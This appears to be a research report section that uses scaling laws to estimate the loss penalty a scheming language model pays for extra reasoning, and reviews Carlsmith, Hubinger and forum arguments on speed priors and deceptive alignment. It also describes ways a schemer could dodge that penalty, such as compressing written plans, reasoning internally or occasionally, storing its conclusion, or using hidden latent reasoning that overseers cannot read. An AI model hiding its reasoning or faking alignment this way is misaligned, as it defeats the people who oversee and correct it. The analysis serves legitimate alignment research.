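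Even strong pressure to be brief leaves some unnecessary reasoning. In the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, Chang, Zhu and colleagues found that about 40 percent of the reasoning came after the model had reached its final answer. In five similar models that other researchers had trained to be brief, the share was 20 to 28 percent. A penalty on this redundant part reduced it to 14 percent. These runs were short, so longer training might remove more, though checking an answer sometimes helps.

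A length penalty also depends on the number of tokens, regardless of their content. A schemer could reduce the penalty by shortening its ordinary work while still writing out its plans, or by compressing those plans into a few words. If it can do this reasoning inside the network without writing anything down, the length penalty doesn't affect the reasoning, and only the much weaker signal from its pass rate remains.

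## Converting a schemer's extra reasoning into a loss penalty

Reasoning that a schemer does inside the network may use capacity that would otherwise lower the loss. Scaling laws, which predict a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data, give a rough estimate of how much higher the loss would be without that capacity. The speed penalty of 4 × 10⁻⁵ nats in earlier sections comes from this conversion.

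### The original conversion

In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula to the losses of more than 400 language models. It became known as the Chinchilla law, after a model they trained:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which no model can avoid because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms are the losses from limited model size and limited data, and together they make up the reducible loss.

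The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so

loss from limited size = 406.4 / (7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 ≈ 0.083 nats

loss from limited data = 410.7 / (1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 ≈ 0.163 nats

The reducible loss is therefore about 0.25 nats. Training takes about C = 6ND arithmetic operations. If developers always split this compute between size and data in the best way, the reducible loss falls in proportion to C^−γ, where

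γ = αβ/(α + β) ≈ 0.15

Now suppose that a schemer wastes 0.1 percent of its compute, a rough figure from Carlsmith, and performs like a model trained with 0.1 percent less. Its loss is higher by

0.15 × 0.001 × 0.25 ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁵ nats per token

This is a tiny difference. Where the better model gives the right token a probability of 0.5, the schemer gives it 0.49998.

The same law gives a price for parameters, which matters because a schemer's goal may be simpler to represent. Losing one millionth of the parameters, or 70,000 of Chinchilla's, raises only the size term:

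0.34 × 0.000001 × 0.083 ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁸ nats per token

If both fractions are right, the wasted compute costs more than a thousand times as much as the simpler goal saves.

### How newer fits change the answer

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed about 240 of the original data points from a published graph and found that the original constants fit them poorly. The original fitting program had stopped too early. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 also inflated the data term by about 13 percent.

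Their refit lowers the penalty to 2.8 × 10⁻⁵ nats and makes it about the same whether the 0.1 percent cut comes out of the model's size or the data. With the original constants, the cut raises the loss by 2.8 × 10⁻⁵ nats if it comes out of size but 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ if it comes out of data. Qiu and colleagues show that equal percentage changes in size and data have equal effects on the loss when the split between them is optimal, and according to the refit, Chinchilla's split is almost exactly optimal.

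The formula itself has problems too. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that more flexible statistical methods fit the Chinchilla data better. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that it makes large errors for small models trained on a lot of data and for large models trained on little. It treats size and data as independent, but in their measurements extra parameters helped more when there was more data. They added one exponent, k, to allow for this:

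L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, fitted this version to models of 48 million to 983 million parameters. When they used it to predict the loss of a model with 1.7 billion parameters, the typical error was 0.006 nats, compared with 0.017 for the Chinchilla formula. With the best split of compute, their fit gives

L = 1.030 + 60.894 × C^−0.084

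The table applies each fit to Chinchilla's budget of about 6 × 10²³ operations, except in the last column, which uses a budget of 10²⁷. It includes a fit for program code from *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025).

| Fit | Reducible loss, nats | γ | Penalty for wasting 0.1% of compute | Penalty for losing a millionth of the parameters | Penalty for wasting 0.1% of 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
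| Original constants | 0.25 | 0.15 | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.16 | 0.18 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Ajroldi and colleagues | 0.61 | 0.084 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 4 × 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| *Scaling Laws for Code* | 0.02 | 0.18 | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 × 10⁻⁹ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |

For general text, the penalty at Chinchilla's budget varies by less than a factor of two, although estimates of the reducible loss vary by a factor of four. Videau and colleagues explain that the reducible loss is so uncertain because training runs measure the total loss, but none is large enough to show how much of it would remain in a perfect model. The penalty varies less because it depends only on how steeply the total loss falls, and fits with a larger reducible loss have a smaller γ, which keeps that slope similar.

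The penalty is about ten times smaller for code, probably because code is much more predictable. It also shrinks as budgets grow, but the fits disagree more about how fast. The newest fit is the least certain here, because Chinchilla is about 40 times the size of the largest model Ajroldi and colleagues trained. They think such fits can extrapolate over roughly a factor of ten but aren't sure about much larger scales.

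*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers often train models on far more data than the best split of compute between model size and data, because smaller models are cheaper to run. Under the newest fit, training a 70-billion-parameter model on ten times as much data increases the loss penalty for giving up 0.1 percent of its parameters by about a third, while the Chinchilla formula predicts no change.

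### Does wasted computation act like a smaller model?

A schemer that wastes computation still has all its parameters and has seen all the training data. To convert the waste into a loss penalty, we need to know how loss depends on computation when the number of parameters is fixed. Looped transformers help separate the two effects because they run the same block of layers several times, which adds computation without adding parameters.

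Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, trained 116 models in which a block ran one, two, four or eight times. They made the block shorter when it ran more often, so every model of a given width did about the same amount of computation per token. Running a block r times helped about as much as multiplying its parameters by r^0.46. For example, a model with 410 million parameters that ran its block four times performed like an ordinary model with 580 million, but took as much compute to train as one with a billion.

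By this measure, 1 percent more repeated computation is equivalent to about 0.46 percent more parameters. If the same rate applies to small reductions in computation, a schemer that wastes 0.1 percent of its computation but keeps every parameter useful has a loss about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ nats higher. If its reasoning also takes up 0.1 percent of the parameters, the increase is closer to 2.8 × 10⁻⁵ nats.

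The exponent depends on the training method and architecture. It fell to 0.38 when Schwethelm and colleagues computed gradients through only the last few passes, and rose to 0.65 when they added parallel connections between passes. Their largest run in these experiments used less than 1/25,000 of Chinchilla's training compute.

Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts*, found that the benefit of repeated passes levels off. They fitted several formulas to models with up to eight passes and used them to predict the loss at 16. The typical error was 0.031 for a power law like the one above and 0.009 for a formula that caps the benefit. Wasting a little computation might therefore barely raise the loss of a model that already repeats its layers many times.

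These experiments measure the value of extra computation, but a schemer's network has an extra task to perform. An added task can raise the loss substantially when capacity is scarce, as it was for the small model that failed to memorize invented biographies.

A more direct test would be to train a model to predict text while also computing something useless for that purpose, such as a running checksum of recent tokens. If the checksum takes up a tenth of the capacity of a 300-million-parameter model, the refitted law predicts that the loss on text will rise by about 0.02 nats. Given the seed variance measured for models of this size, an increase that large would equal three standard errors with about three runs with the checksum and three without. A much smaller increase would mean that the model had spare capacity. Applying the result to a waste of 0.1 percent would still require assuming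 that the increase in loss stays proportional to the waste when the waste is small.

### Serial depth and parallel reasoning

The 0.1 percent figure assumes that a schemer uses ten of at most 10,000 serial steps to decide to play along, and that it starts the task only after deciding. Steps are serial if each needs the result of the one before. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines a model's opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation it can do without interpretable intermediate steps, such as written reasoning.

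Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, count these steps with operations that each combine two numbers into one. For a standard transformer, the depth is roughly

layers × (4 log₂ width + log₂ context length + 17)

where width is the length of the vector that represents each token inside the network. With 80 layers, a width of 8,192 and a context of 4,096 tokens, this comes to 81 steps per layer and 6,480 in total. Among open models that reason in writing, they found none deeper than 17,000 steps. A limit of 10,000 is therefore about right for a large transformer.

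But ten of these steps are only an eighth of a layer, about enough to add a thousand numbers. Working out that good behavior now will bring more gold coins later probably takes several layers. If each of the ten steps took a whole layer, the reasoning would delay the task by an eighth of the network's depth.

The loss penalty from that delay depends on how much a model gains from depth. In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) split the size term of the Chinchilla law into a width part and a depth part. They found that the depth part is roughly inversely proportional to the number of layers, and the width part to the width. The number of parameters grows with depth times the square of width, so the depth part should be a third of the size term in a model with the best ratio of depth to width. For Chinchilla, that is about 0.028 nats.

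The table applies this figure to three versions of the same reasoning in an 80-layer model. In the last row, the reasoning runs alongside the task, so the estimate uses the share of capacity the reasoning occupies.

| How the reasoning runs | Penalty, nats per token |
|---|---|
| The task waits for ten elementary steps | 4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| The task waits for ten layers | 4 × 10⁻³ |
| The reasoning uses 0.1% of each of ten layers, and the task doesn't wait | 4 × 10⁻⁶ |

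The penalty varies by a factor of a thousand across the rows, far more than between scaling laws. For ordinary text, the evidence favors something like the last row. Liu and colleagues measured how much each layer changes the vector for a token. In one model with 410 million parameters, the middle layers made small changes of similar size for 99.6 percent of tokens, and deeper models made smaller changes per layer. They conclude that most layers probably make similar corrections whose errors average out, instead of each building on the last. If so, most of the network can work on the task while a small part decides whether to cooperate with training. Diverting layers from the task still raises the loss, because averaging over fewer of them leaves more error.

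However, Liu and colleagues can't rule out groups of layers that depend on each other. When they traced how a model completed "The Space Needle is in downtown", an earlier group of layers seemed to recall facts about the Space Needle and a later group seemed to select Seattle. Their results also describe average loss, and a delay of ten layers could matter much more on a problem that needs many dependent steps. But such problems may make up only a small part of the training text.

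### Always-on, occasional and stored reasoning

The conversion also assumes that the schemer does the extra reasoning on every token. The table keeps the original constants and shows how the penalty changes if the schemer reasons less often, or stores its conclusion and skips the extra reasoning entirely.

| Case | What the schemer uses | Average penalty, nats per token |
|---|---|---|
| Always on | 0.1% of its compute on every token | 4 × 10⁻⁵ |
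| Occasional | The same compute on one token in 10,000 | 4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Stored | One millionth of its parameters | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |

In the earlier example of SGD on a straight slope, a loss gap had to be about 3 × 10⁻⁸ nats to outweigh noise and 10⁻⁵ nats for the weights to cover the whole distance. The always-on penalty is four times the larger limit. The stored penalty barely reaches the noise limit, and the occasional penalty is well below it.

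A schemer could plausibly reason only occasionally, because a transformer can use the results of computations on earlier tokens when it processes later ones. The schemer could work out its plan once near the start of a long document and refer back to it. It could also do this reasoning on an easy token, such as the second half of a common word, where extra computation would hardly improve the prediction.

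Two other loss penalties could be larger than the one from the occasional reasoning. The parameters that perform the reasoning take up space even when they aren't in use. If they make up a millionth of the model, they add about 3 × 10⁻⁸ nats. The model may also need to check on every token whether to reason. If this check takes 1 percent as much compute as the reasoning, it adds 4 × 10⁻⁷ nats, a hundred times the penalty in the table.

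The occasional penalty might be easier to detect in training than its average suggests, because it is still 4 × 10⁻⁵ nats on the affected tokens. A run of 10¹³ tokens contains a billion such tokens. If other text adds no noise to the relevant weights, the slope is about 13 times the noise. But SGD would need about 2.5 billion steps to move those weights far enough. Adam could be much faster if the weights do have so little noise.

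If a schemer stores its conclusion, the loss penalty per parameter may not apply at all. A model whose goal is just to do the task also has to represent that goal somewhere. If the schemer's stored conclusion takes no more space than that goal, the schemer could have no penalty, or even an advantage.

### From separate models to a change within one model

Researchers fit scaling laws to models trained separately. Ajroldi and colleagues, for example, used models that roughly doubled in size at each step and picked the best learning rate and batch size for each. The conversion uses the slope of a smooth curve through these models to estimate the effect of a 0.1 percent change. The group's formula had a typical error on the largest model of more than 100 times the penalty, so the runs can't confirm that such a small change has the predicted effect.

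The law also describes models that had the capacity from the start of training. When a schemer stops its extra reasoning, the loss falls only as the model learns to use the freed capacity. A penalty of 4 × 10⁻⁵ nats is therefore the total improvement available, and the slope at the start could be zero. The path away from scheming would then resemble the earlier flat path, where the whole drop came at the far end and crossing took about 100,000 times as long as on a steady slope. If useful circuits can gradually take over the same weights, the loss could fall along the whole path.

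### Reasoning in writing

All these estimates concern computation inside a forward pass, the single run through the layers that produces each token. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) explains that a standard transformer can do a longer chain of dependent steps than one pass allows only by writing a token and reading it back. In its experiments, small transformers solved a kind of algebra problem at every length when they could write out their reasoning, and did no better than chance when the researchers erased it. A schemer may therefore have to work out a complicated plan in writing.

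The scaling-law conversion doesn't apply to written reasoning. Each written token gets its own forward pass, so 20 tokens about scheming don't take any layers away from the tokens of the answer. In an answer of 10,000 tokens, they add 0.2 percent to the compute, twice the share in the always-on case, but they may not reduce the reward unless training penalizes length. Pretraining doesn't normally penalize them, because the model predicts existing text instead of writing its own.

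Some newer designs blur this distinction by passing hidden vectors from one step of reasoning to the next without turning them into words. Sheffield and colleagues calculate that this multiplies the opaque serial depth by the number of hidden steps. With 100 such steps, the 80-layer example would have a depth of 648,000, and ten elementary steps would be 0.0015 percent of it. Scheming would then take up a smaller share of the model's computation and be harder for overseers to read.

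## Published estimates of how large the penalty must be

The figure of 0.1 percent of compute comes from a short calculation in Carlsmith's discussion of speed costs. Carlsmith asked whether a schemer loses more by reasoning for longer than it gains by having a simpler goal, but left open whether training would respond to a loss that small.

### Carlsmith's calculation

Carlsmith imagines a network that processes each input in a single pass, with 1,000 layers and fewer than 10,000 serial steps. A schemer needs at least ten of those steps to decide to play along, and only then starts working toward reward. The decision therefore uses about 0.1 percent of the compute that could have gone to earning reward, equivalent to one of the network's 1,000 layers.

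The estimate of 0.1 percent is low because it assumes the most steps the network could have in total, 10,000, and the fewest the decision could take, ten. It also leaves out the work of watching for a chance to escape. However, the assumption that the task has to wait during the decision raises the estimate, because a network that can decide and work at the same time loses much less.

A model with its developers' goals has to represent a concept such as honesty, or at least something that points to it, and a simpler goal saves those parameters. Carlsmith allows one million parameters for this in a trillion-parameter model, or 0.0001 percent, and regards even that as generous. Other rough calculations in the same report put the saving closer to 100 parameters.

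The two percentages differ by a factor of 1,000, but one is a share of compute and the other a share of parameters, so comparing them requires a way to convert between the two. Carlsmith had none, and argued only that it would be strange for so few parameters to matter more than so much compute. The scaling laws in the previous section provide a conversion, and it supports Carlsmith's view that the compute matters more. SGD might still favor simplicity very strongly for reasons unrelated to performance, but Carlsmith saw no reason to expect that.

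Carlsmith called this "a very initial and hazy calculation". It may not apply to networks that loop, that reason about scheming in parallel with the task, or that store their decision from one pass to the next. A stored decision takes up space, though, so storing it would replace some of the speed penalty with a complexity penalty.

The more important caveat is about slack, because training has to optimize very hard to respond to 0.1 percent of compute, let alone 0.0001 percent of parameters, and Carlsmith wasn't sure that it does. A slightly larger scratchpad might matter more than either. Carlsmith added that if noise hides both differences, the right estimate of how likely scheming is depends on how likely it seemed before anyone considered them.

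### A comparison without a threshold

In Carlsmith's comparison, the speed penalty for scheming far outweighs the advantage of a simpler goal. This holds whether or not either difference is large enough to affect training. If training is insensitive to any waste below 1 percent of compute, neither has an effect. If it responds to anything above 0.01 percent, it favors the non-schemer. Determining which case applies requires an estimate of the smallest penalty that affects training, and neither Carlsmith nor the other writers discussed below give one.

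Hubinger's *How likely is deceptive alignment?* comes closest to identifying the missing quantity. It describes developers as some number of bits "underwater", meaning that training favors deceptive models and developers need that many bits of pressure to reverse this. Hubinger didn't estimate the number, but ten bits might require only combining several models, while ten thousand might require redesigning training from the ground up.

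If each bit doubles the odds, a loss penalty of Δ is roughly equivalent to Δ/(T ln 2) bits under the Gibbs distribution, where T is the effective temperature. With Δ = 4 × 10⁻⁵ nats and the temperature estimated for GPT-2-small, that is about 2,200 bits, which would easily overcome a deficit of ten bits but not one of 10,000. The conversion holds only if training can reach both solutions and has time to equilibrate between them.

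### Storing a goal or deriving it again

The blog post *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* argues in more detail that efficiency works against deception. It compares three idealized programs.

| Program | What it stores | What it works out each time |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | A goal close to what training rewards | How to do the task |
| Slow deceptive | The simplest possible goal | Why to play along, what training rewards, and how to do the task |
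| Fast deceptive | Both goals, and a test for whether training is over | Whether training is over, and how to do the task |

The fast deceptive program is both larger and slower than the honest one, so it loses on both counts. The slow deceptive program is smaller but takes longer. The honest program beats it if

extra storage for the honest goal < k × time needed to derive that goal again

where k is the amount of storage that training treats as equal to one unit of time. The post's reason for expecting a large enough k is that finding a fact by search means considering several wrong candidates first, so storing the fact should usually be cheaper. Chess programs offer some support, since matching a few years of better heuristics took an exponential increase in computing power. But the post gives no value for k and describes the underlying intuition as vague.

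One commenter objected that a capable planner would work out what training rewards as part of its ordinary planning, so it would need almost no extra time. The reply was that an honest program could then take the same shortcut and save the storage. Another commenter doubted that trained networks divide into a goal and a general-purpose planner. That objection is harder to answer because the comparison depends on changing the goal while keeping the planner the same.

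The post also proposes training the model with very little computation time at first, then increasing it in small steps until the model performs well. The honest program needs less time, so it should succeed first. *Deception I ain't got time for that* similarly argues that favoring programs that use less computation may help avoid deceptive ones.

For a difference of 0.1 percent, though, if each step adds 10 percent more time, there is only about a 1 percent chance that some step gives the honest program enough time and the deceptive one too little. Raising that chance to 50 percent would take steps of about 0.2 percent. Developers would then have to identify the first step that gave good performance, and seed variance would probably prevent them from doing so.

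### The price of favoring speed

Hubinger agrees that deceptive models do worse on speed and sees some hope in that, but thinks a strong bias toward speed would hurt performance too much. The evidence is double descent, a pattern in which loss on new data first falls as models grow, then rises to a peak at about the size where they can just fit all their training data, and then falls again. A strong speed bias would choose the smallest model that fits the data, which is at the peak. Hubinger explains this by saying that simple programs predict the real world better than fast ones.

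*Musings on the Speed Prior* says a bias of this kind must favor good models over bad ones, be competitive to implement, and favor models that generalize well. Double descent is evidence about generalization, but it may not apply to today's language models. Carlsmith relays researcher Rohin Shah's point that current models don't fit their training data, and a model that sees most of its text only once is far from the double descent peak.

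Hubinger's objection also concerns a bias that developers would add on purpose. If a schemer's wasted compute raises the loss, ordinary training already favors removing it, and removing it would improve performance.

Hubinger also considers the milder option of rewarding low computation on each input, such as short written reasoning, instead of limiting the maximum. This could discourage deception on easy inputs, where it is extra work, but leave it in place on hard ones, where the model has to reason at length anyway. The arithmetic of length penalties in reinforcement learning suggests the same.

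### Spreading the cost over training

One researcher argued that a deceptive model would work out its strategy a few times and then recall it when needed instead of deriving it again, which would spread the speed penalty over a very long training run. A rule such as "when you see X, start the takeover" would also be a tiny part of everything the model knows, so pressure toward simplicity could hardly remove it without removing much of the model's other knowledge.

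Others asked how SGD would store the conclusion. An ordinary language model carries nothing from one training example to the next except changes to its weights. One skeptic pointed out that a transformer can't multiply long numbers in a single pass, although multiplication would help it predict text much more directly than a plan to seize power would. The skeptic also thought that people saw what a model can do over many passes, while it writes out its reasoning, and wrongly assumed it could do the same in one.

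Defenders of the argument replied that the deceptive reasoning might take only about six steps, far fewer than it takes to multiply two five-digit numbers. They added that language models already predict what human deceivers say next, which requires some of the same reasoning. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior* concedes that speed pressure may vanish if a model has a memory that lasts between episodes. One commenter suggested measuring thinking time per chess move or per predicted word instead, which would preserve some speed pressure even in a single very long episode.

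The loss estimates also suggest that a schemer could remove about 99.9 percent of its penalty by storing its conclusion instead of reasoning on every token. Giving up scheming altogether would remove only the remaining 0.1 percent or so. If storing the conclusion takes a smaller change to the weights than giving up scheming, a gradient against the extra reasoning could easily produce a more efficient schemer.

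### How tightly loss constrains training

These arguments assume that SGD is more likely to find a model with lower loss than one with higher loss. One critic objected that people describe two algorithms in English, judge which would have the lower loss, and conclude that SGD will pick that one. The critic argued that training doesn't minimize loss that thoroughly. Developers stop early to save compute, and a small model trained on the data alone, even to convergence, has a substantially higher loss than it would reach through distillation, in which it learns from a larger model's probabilities.

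Distillation is good evidence that SGD fails to find better solutions that a network could represent. It is weaker evidence that SGD fails to follow a small downhill slope, because distillation also changes the slopes.

Hubinger defended the reasoning as a way to simplify a hard problem. He argued that training selects on some unknown mixture of loss and inductive bias, so we can hold one fixed, ask what the other favors, and then do the reverse. The critic replied that nobody knows that training works this way either.

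Carlsmith answered that this disagreement is about slack, and that the strength of the report's arguments depends on how much slack there is. He also noted that taking loss seriously doesn't always favor models that think hard about training, because schemers and reward seekers both put effort into that and may both lose to a model that just does the task.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* takes a middle position: reward is important but doesn't determine the outcome. In its simplest version, schemers, reward seekers and models with a patchwork of narrow habits can all earn the maximum reward. Speed might favor reward seekers over schemers, and habits over both. But a schemer can rely on quick habits for most of its work, which would reduce its disadvantage.

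A commenter pointed out that slowness counts against a model only by lowering its reward. An estimate of the reward a schemer loses by wasting compute therefore already includes most of the speed pressure, and adding a separate penalty for slowness would count most of that pressure twice.

According to the same post, many current models probably never learn some kinds of cheating that would raise their reward, because they don't try them during reinforcement learning. The reward they miss this way could be much larger than what a schemer loses by thinking a little longer. Training can therefore leave a lot of reward unclaimed, though here the cause is a lack of exploration rather than gradient noise.

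### A forecast about reasoning models

In 2025 one researcher made a more specific prediction about a model that writes a short passage of scheming at the start of its reasoning. The researcher put a 75 percent probability on the scheming surviving about as much reinforcement learning as DeepSeek-R1-Zero had, with a mild length penalty, because this kind of training has enough slack and explores poorly. The researcher reported no experimental result with the prediction. The 75 percent applies to the experiment, not to the broader claim, since an experiment can fail for unrelated reasons.

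The researcher didn't think scheming was especially likely overall. In the same analysis, the researcher lowered an estimate of its probability from about 25 percent to about 15 percent for the first systems that could speed up alignment research tenfold. One reason was that reinforcement learning teaches current models so little that their reasoning stays close to the human writing they learned from. Someone can therefore reject the speed argument and still become less worried about schemers.

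A long exchange in the comments concerned a different claim, that reasoning models show no signs of scheming in their written reasoning. One commenter described an OpenAI model that speculated at length, in many environments, about what its graders would reward. The researcher replied that those environments tempted models to break rules, and that the claim applied only to ordinary training.

Judging by the earlier GRPO example, 75 percent looks too high for the written passage, though this depends on details that the prediction leaves open. In that example, a 20-token passage stands out after about 22,500 episodes if every answer in each group is correct and half of the answers include the passage. If only 1 percent of answers omit it, the number rises to about 570,000. R1-Zero's training used about 5.3 million episodes, so the passage should shrink if even 11 percent of them fall in all-correct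 groups.

But the passage would remain if the reward depended mostly on passing or failing and the penalty was tiny, or if every answer contained the passage at full length. Even if the passage disappeared, the schemer could keep its plans in a shorter or unwritten form.

### Testing a 0.1 percent cost

If wasting 0.1 percent of compute adds 4 × 10⁻⁵ nats to the loss, the penalty is far above the limits that data and temperature set in the earlier pretraining examples. The shape of the path and the time available matter much more than those limits.

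The table expresses the other limits as the smallest waste that training would remove. The pretraining rows assume a million steps of SGD, a learning rate that falls steadily from 0.1 to zero, a distance of 1 between the two solutions, and extra reasoning on every token unless otherwise noted. The reinforcement learning rows assume 5.3 million episodes.

| Condition | Smallest waste removed | Does training select against 0.1%? |
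|---|---|---|
| Pretraining: loss falls steadily along the path from the start | 0.05% of compute | Yes |
| The slope first appears halfway through the run | 0.2% | Only partly |
| The slope first appears 90% of the way through | 5% | No |
| Steady slope, but average curvature rises by 1% along the path | About 0.7% | No |
| Flat path, with the whole drop at the far end | No practical amount | No |
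| Barrier well above 2 × 10⁻⁷ nats | None, unless the waste also lowers the barrier | No |
| Extra reasoning on one token in 10,000 | More than all the compute on those tokens | No |
| Conclusion stored in the weights | Almost no compute left to save | No |
| Reinforcement learning on pass or fail alone | 0.13 points of pass rate | Not quite, if it lowers the pass rate by 0.1 points |
| GRPO with a length penalty, half of the groups all correct | About 0.07% of answer length | Yes |
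| The same extra text in every answer | None | No |

These thresholds are rough because they combine a scaling law for large models, noise measured in GPT-2-small, and illustrative values for distance and learning rate. The length-penalty row assumes that answer lengths vary by 20 percent around their average. For pass-or-fail training, nobody has shown that losing 0.1 percent of compute lowers the pass rate by 0.1 points, and on easy tasks the pass rate might not fall at all.

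The learning rate keeps falling, so a slope that appears later moves the weights less. With a penalty of 4 × 10⁻⁵ nats, the weights reach the better solution only if the slope appears within the first 29 percent of the run. If it appears halfway through the run, they cover only half the distance. If the better solution is a tenth as far away, the slope can appear as late as 93 percent of the way through.

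The curvature row shows that a small rise in curvature along the path can cancel the penalty. If average curvature rises by 1 percent, the entropic force is stronger than the slope until the learning rate has dropped to about 6 percent of its peak. The weights can then cover only about 0.2 percent of the distance before training ends. If curvature fell along the path instead, the entropic force would push the weights toward the better solution.

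Adam could relax the limits on travel time, but only if the relevant parameters have little gradient noise. It wouldn't remove a barrier.

Several rows would change under a different answer to Carlsmith's question of whether the task has to wait for the reasoning. If the reasoning runs alongside the task and uses 0.1 percent of each of ten layers, the estimated penalty drops to 4 × 10⁻⁶ nats, which is too small even for the steady slope in the first row. If the task has to wait for ten whole layers in an 80-layer model, the penalty rises to 4 × 10⁻³ nats, which is enough to overcome the late start and the rise in curvature, but not the flat path or a barrier that the penalty doesn't lower.
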